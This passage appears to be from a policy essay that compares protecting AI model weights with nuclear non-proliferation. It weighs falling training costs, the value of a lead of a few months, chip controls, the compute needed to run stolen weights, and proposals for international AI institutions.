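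Matching an existing model gets cheaper over time, even for competitors who steal nothing. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train. If algorithms kept improving at their recent rate, matching a model with that training cost would take about $1.2 million four years later, even if chip prices stayed the same. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer chips matched frontier performance within a year.

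Making bomb material has also become cheaper. A modern centrifuge plant uses about a fiftieth as much electricity as the older gaseous diffusion plants did for the same enrichment. But that improvement took decades, and a centrifuge plant is still hard to hide.

Training the most advanced models, on the other hand, keeps getting more expensive. Falling costs therefore matter most for dangers that begin at a fixed level of ability. If a model needs a certain level of skill to help an amateur make a virus, more and more developers will be able to afford to train a model that has it. Falling costs are less of a threat to a country that wants to stay ahead of its rivals, because its own developers also benefit from them.

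### What a delay of months is worth

If others will soon have the same capability anyway, protecting the weights mainly delays their access to it. Suppose a company uses a new model internally for four months before releasing it, and an open-weight equivalent appears three months after that. A thief who takes the weights on the first day of internal use has them seven months before the equivalent is available. Stealing them at release gives a three-month lead, and stealing them in the seventh month means taking a large risk for a lead of a few weeks. Security should therefore be strongest from the last stages of training until release, and a company that secures the weights only after launch misses most of the benefit.

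Plutonium-239, by contrast, has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so a stolen can of it would be dangerous for longer than any government has lasted. The highly enriched uranium in Project Sapphire was still worth removing 13 years after its programme had ended.

A lead of a few months can be very valuable if somebody uses it, most clearly in finding security flaws. Epoch AI reports that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. A company whose closed model is six months ahead at finding flaws can help software makers find and repair them before attackers can download a similar model. Thieves who get the model first can use those six months to attack.

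A lead of a few months also matters when a model speeds up AI research. If the model doubles the pace, its owner does a year's work in six months. A rival who steals it on the first day gets the same speedup, so the owner doesn't gain the extra six months' lead. The longer the speedup lasts, the more lead the owner loses to an early theft, particularly if each improved model speeds up work on the next.

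A third use of the time is diplomacy. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, Brundage compares AI with Iran's nuclear programme. The 2015 agreement aimed to keep Iran about a year away from having enough material for a bomb, which gave other governments time to negotiate if Iran changed course. He warns that the equivalent delay for AI might be months for some dangerous steps but only hours or minutes for others, in which case protecting the weights would leave very little time to negotiate.

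Patient terrorists who want help with a biological weapon, on the other hand, lose little by waiting seven months to download a model instead of trying to steal one now, because defenses such as better ventilation and mask stockpiles would take years to put in place. Governments that care about biological weapons therefore need both to protect the weights and to stop developers from publishing models with the same skill. Either policy alone may achieve little, since terrorists could still download or steal a model.

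Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that open-weight models have already caught up so much in cybersecurity that restricting one closed model doesn't matter much. This overstates the case while open-weight models are still about six months behind, because software makers can fix many vulnerabilities in that time. The argument would hold for a closed model if an equally capable open-weight model had already been available to download for a month.

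### Whether chips are the scarce material

One reply is that AI does have a scarce material, but it's chips rather than weights. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes this case and includes a comparison with uranium. Large clusters of chips are detectable, chips can be counted and withheld, and a handful of companies control the key steps in making them. A competitor that distils a model or trains one independently still needs chips, so controls on chips cover routes that guarding the weights can't.

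Brundage, a co-author of that paper, thinks chip supply chains should be much easier to monitor than nuclear ones. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the most advanced chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines it needs, while nine countries already have nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers answers that smugglers have moved Nvidia chips into China in large numbers despite export controls, and that China may eventually make equivalents. Both points weaken the case for relying on chip controls for decades, but they matter less over the few years when a given generation of chips is the best available.

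With stolen weights there's a more basic limit, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Suppose a training run needs 10^26 calculations and each chip performs 4 × 10^14 per second, which is about what an Nvidia H100 does in practice. The run takes 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 32,000 chips for 90 days. To run the finished model, a thief mainly needs enough memory to hold it. The published Kimi K3 file is 1.56 terabytes and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 20 chips would just hold the file and 24 would leave some memory for the computation.

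That is more than a thousand times fewer. At 2025 prices the 24 chips would cost about $750,000, which a criminal gang could afford, and they would fit in a small room. They would exceed the limit of 16 H100s in the draft treaty that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but inspectors could enforce that limit only if they found the chips. Brundage expects that it will be feasible to track the world's ten largest data centres, much harder to track the top hundred, and harder still to track the top thousand, all of which would be far larger than a 24-chip cluster.

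Having so few chips would limit what the thief could do. If each chip produced 100 tokens a second, together they could run about 50 AI agents, each writing 50 tokens a second. That might be enough to find software flaws or plan one attack, but not to serve millions of customers or replace a large company's research staff. The need for chips therefore constrains a state or company that wants to use a stolen model at scale, but only weakly constrains a small group that wants to do harm.

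Theft is most useful to someone with enough chips to run a model widely but not enough to train one as good. A country under export controls could be in this position. AsiaOne notes that distillation could undercut American limits on chip sales to China, and in November 2026 the US government announced that it would tighten those limits. Stolen weights would undercut the limits more, because the thief would not have to train a model at all. A government that restricts a rival's chips gives the rival more reason to steal weights, so it should pay for better protection at the same time.

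### What remains of the nuclear frame

An AI Frontiers article describes the nuclear non-proliferation system as a kind of export cartel. It argues that the system works because its members control something others can't get without them, and that AI has no equivalent. Controls on AI can still delay competitors, but someone then has to decide how to use the time. The article adds that even an old, crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while the value of AI depends on how well it performs. If a slightly older open-weight model is good enough for most business, criminal and military purposes, restricting access to the best one changes little. The article argues that governments should instead build on existing bodies and standards, such as those for medicines and aviation.

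This is a good argument against trying to keep AI permanently in a few hands, but a weaker one against guarding weights, since a lead of months can justify months of security. The threat from some AI abilities may also rise sharply at a threshold. A model that can nearly guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus is much less of a threat than one that can do so reliably. AI Frontiers accepts that superintelligence might give whoever gets it first a lasting advantage, but considers this unproven. If that happened, the weights would be a more tempting target than any stock of plutonium.

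Klyman and Piliero also expect capable models to spread, and would put more effort into limiting what states do with them. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 on rules to prevent dangerous encounters at sea, even though neither could abolish the other's navy. Klyman and Piliero suggest similar rules for giving notice of AI incidents and large training runs. They also want countries to be responsible for what their companies do, as they already are in outer space. Such rules could survive changes in technology because they don't depend on keeping anything scarce, but they wouldn't bind a criminal with a stolen model.

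Some defenders of the nuclear comparison still see its institutions as a model for AI, even if AI capabilities can't be kept scarce permanently. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the philanthropy Longview, told CyberScoop in 2023 that the nuclear regime began very weak and improved after its failures, and that only nine states have the bomb after about 80 years. The political scientist Robert Trager was more pessimistic in the same article, saying he knew of no case in which major powers had agreed to limit a technology that they thought was vital to their security and that had no military substitute.

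Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, suggested copying the bargain that makes the IAEA popular with most of its members. Countries that accept controls on advanced AI would get easier access to powerful models for peaceful work, without getting the weights. This would give countries a reason to join, but each customer could distil the model by saving its answers and training another model on them. American nuclear supply agreements deal with a similar problem by forbidding customers to reprocess spent fuel without consent. A supplier of AI models could also forbid distillation, but the ban would be much harder to enforce, because a customer can distil a model with saved text and some chips, without the heavily shielded plant that reprocessing requires.
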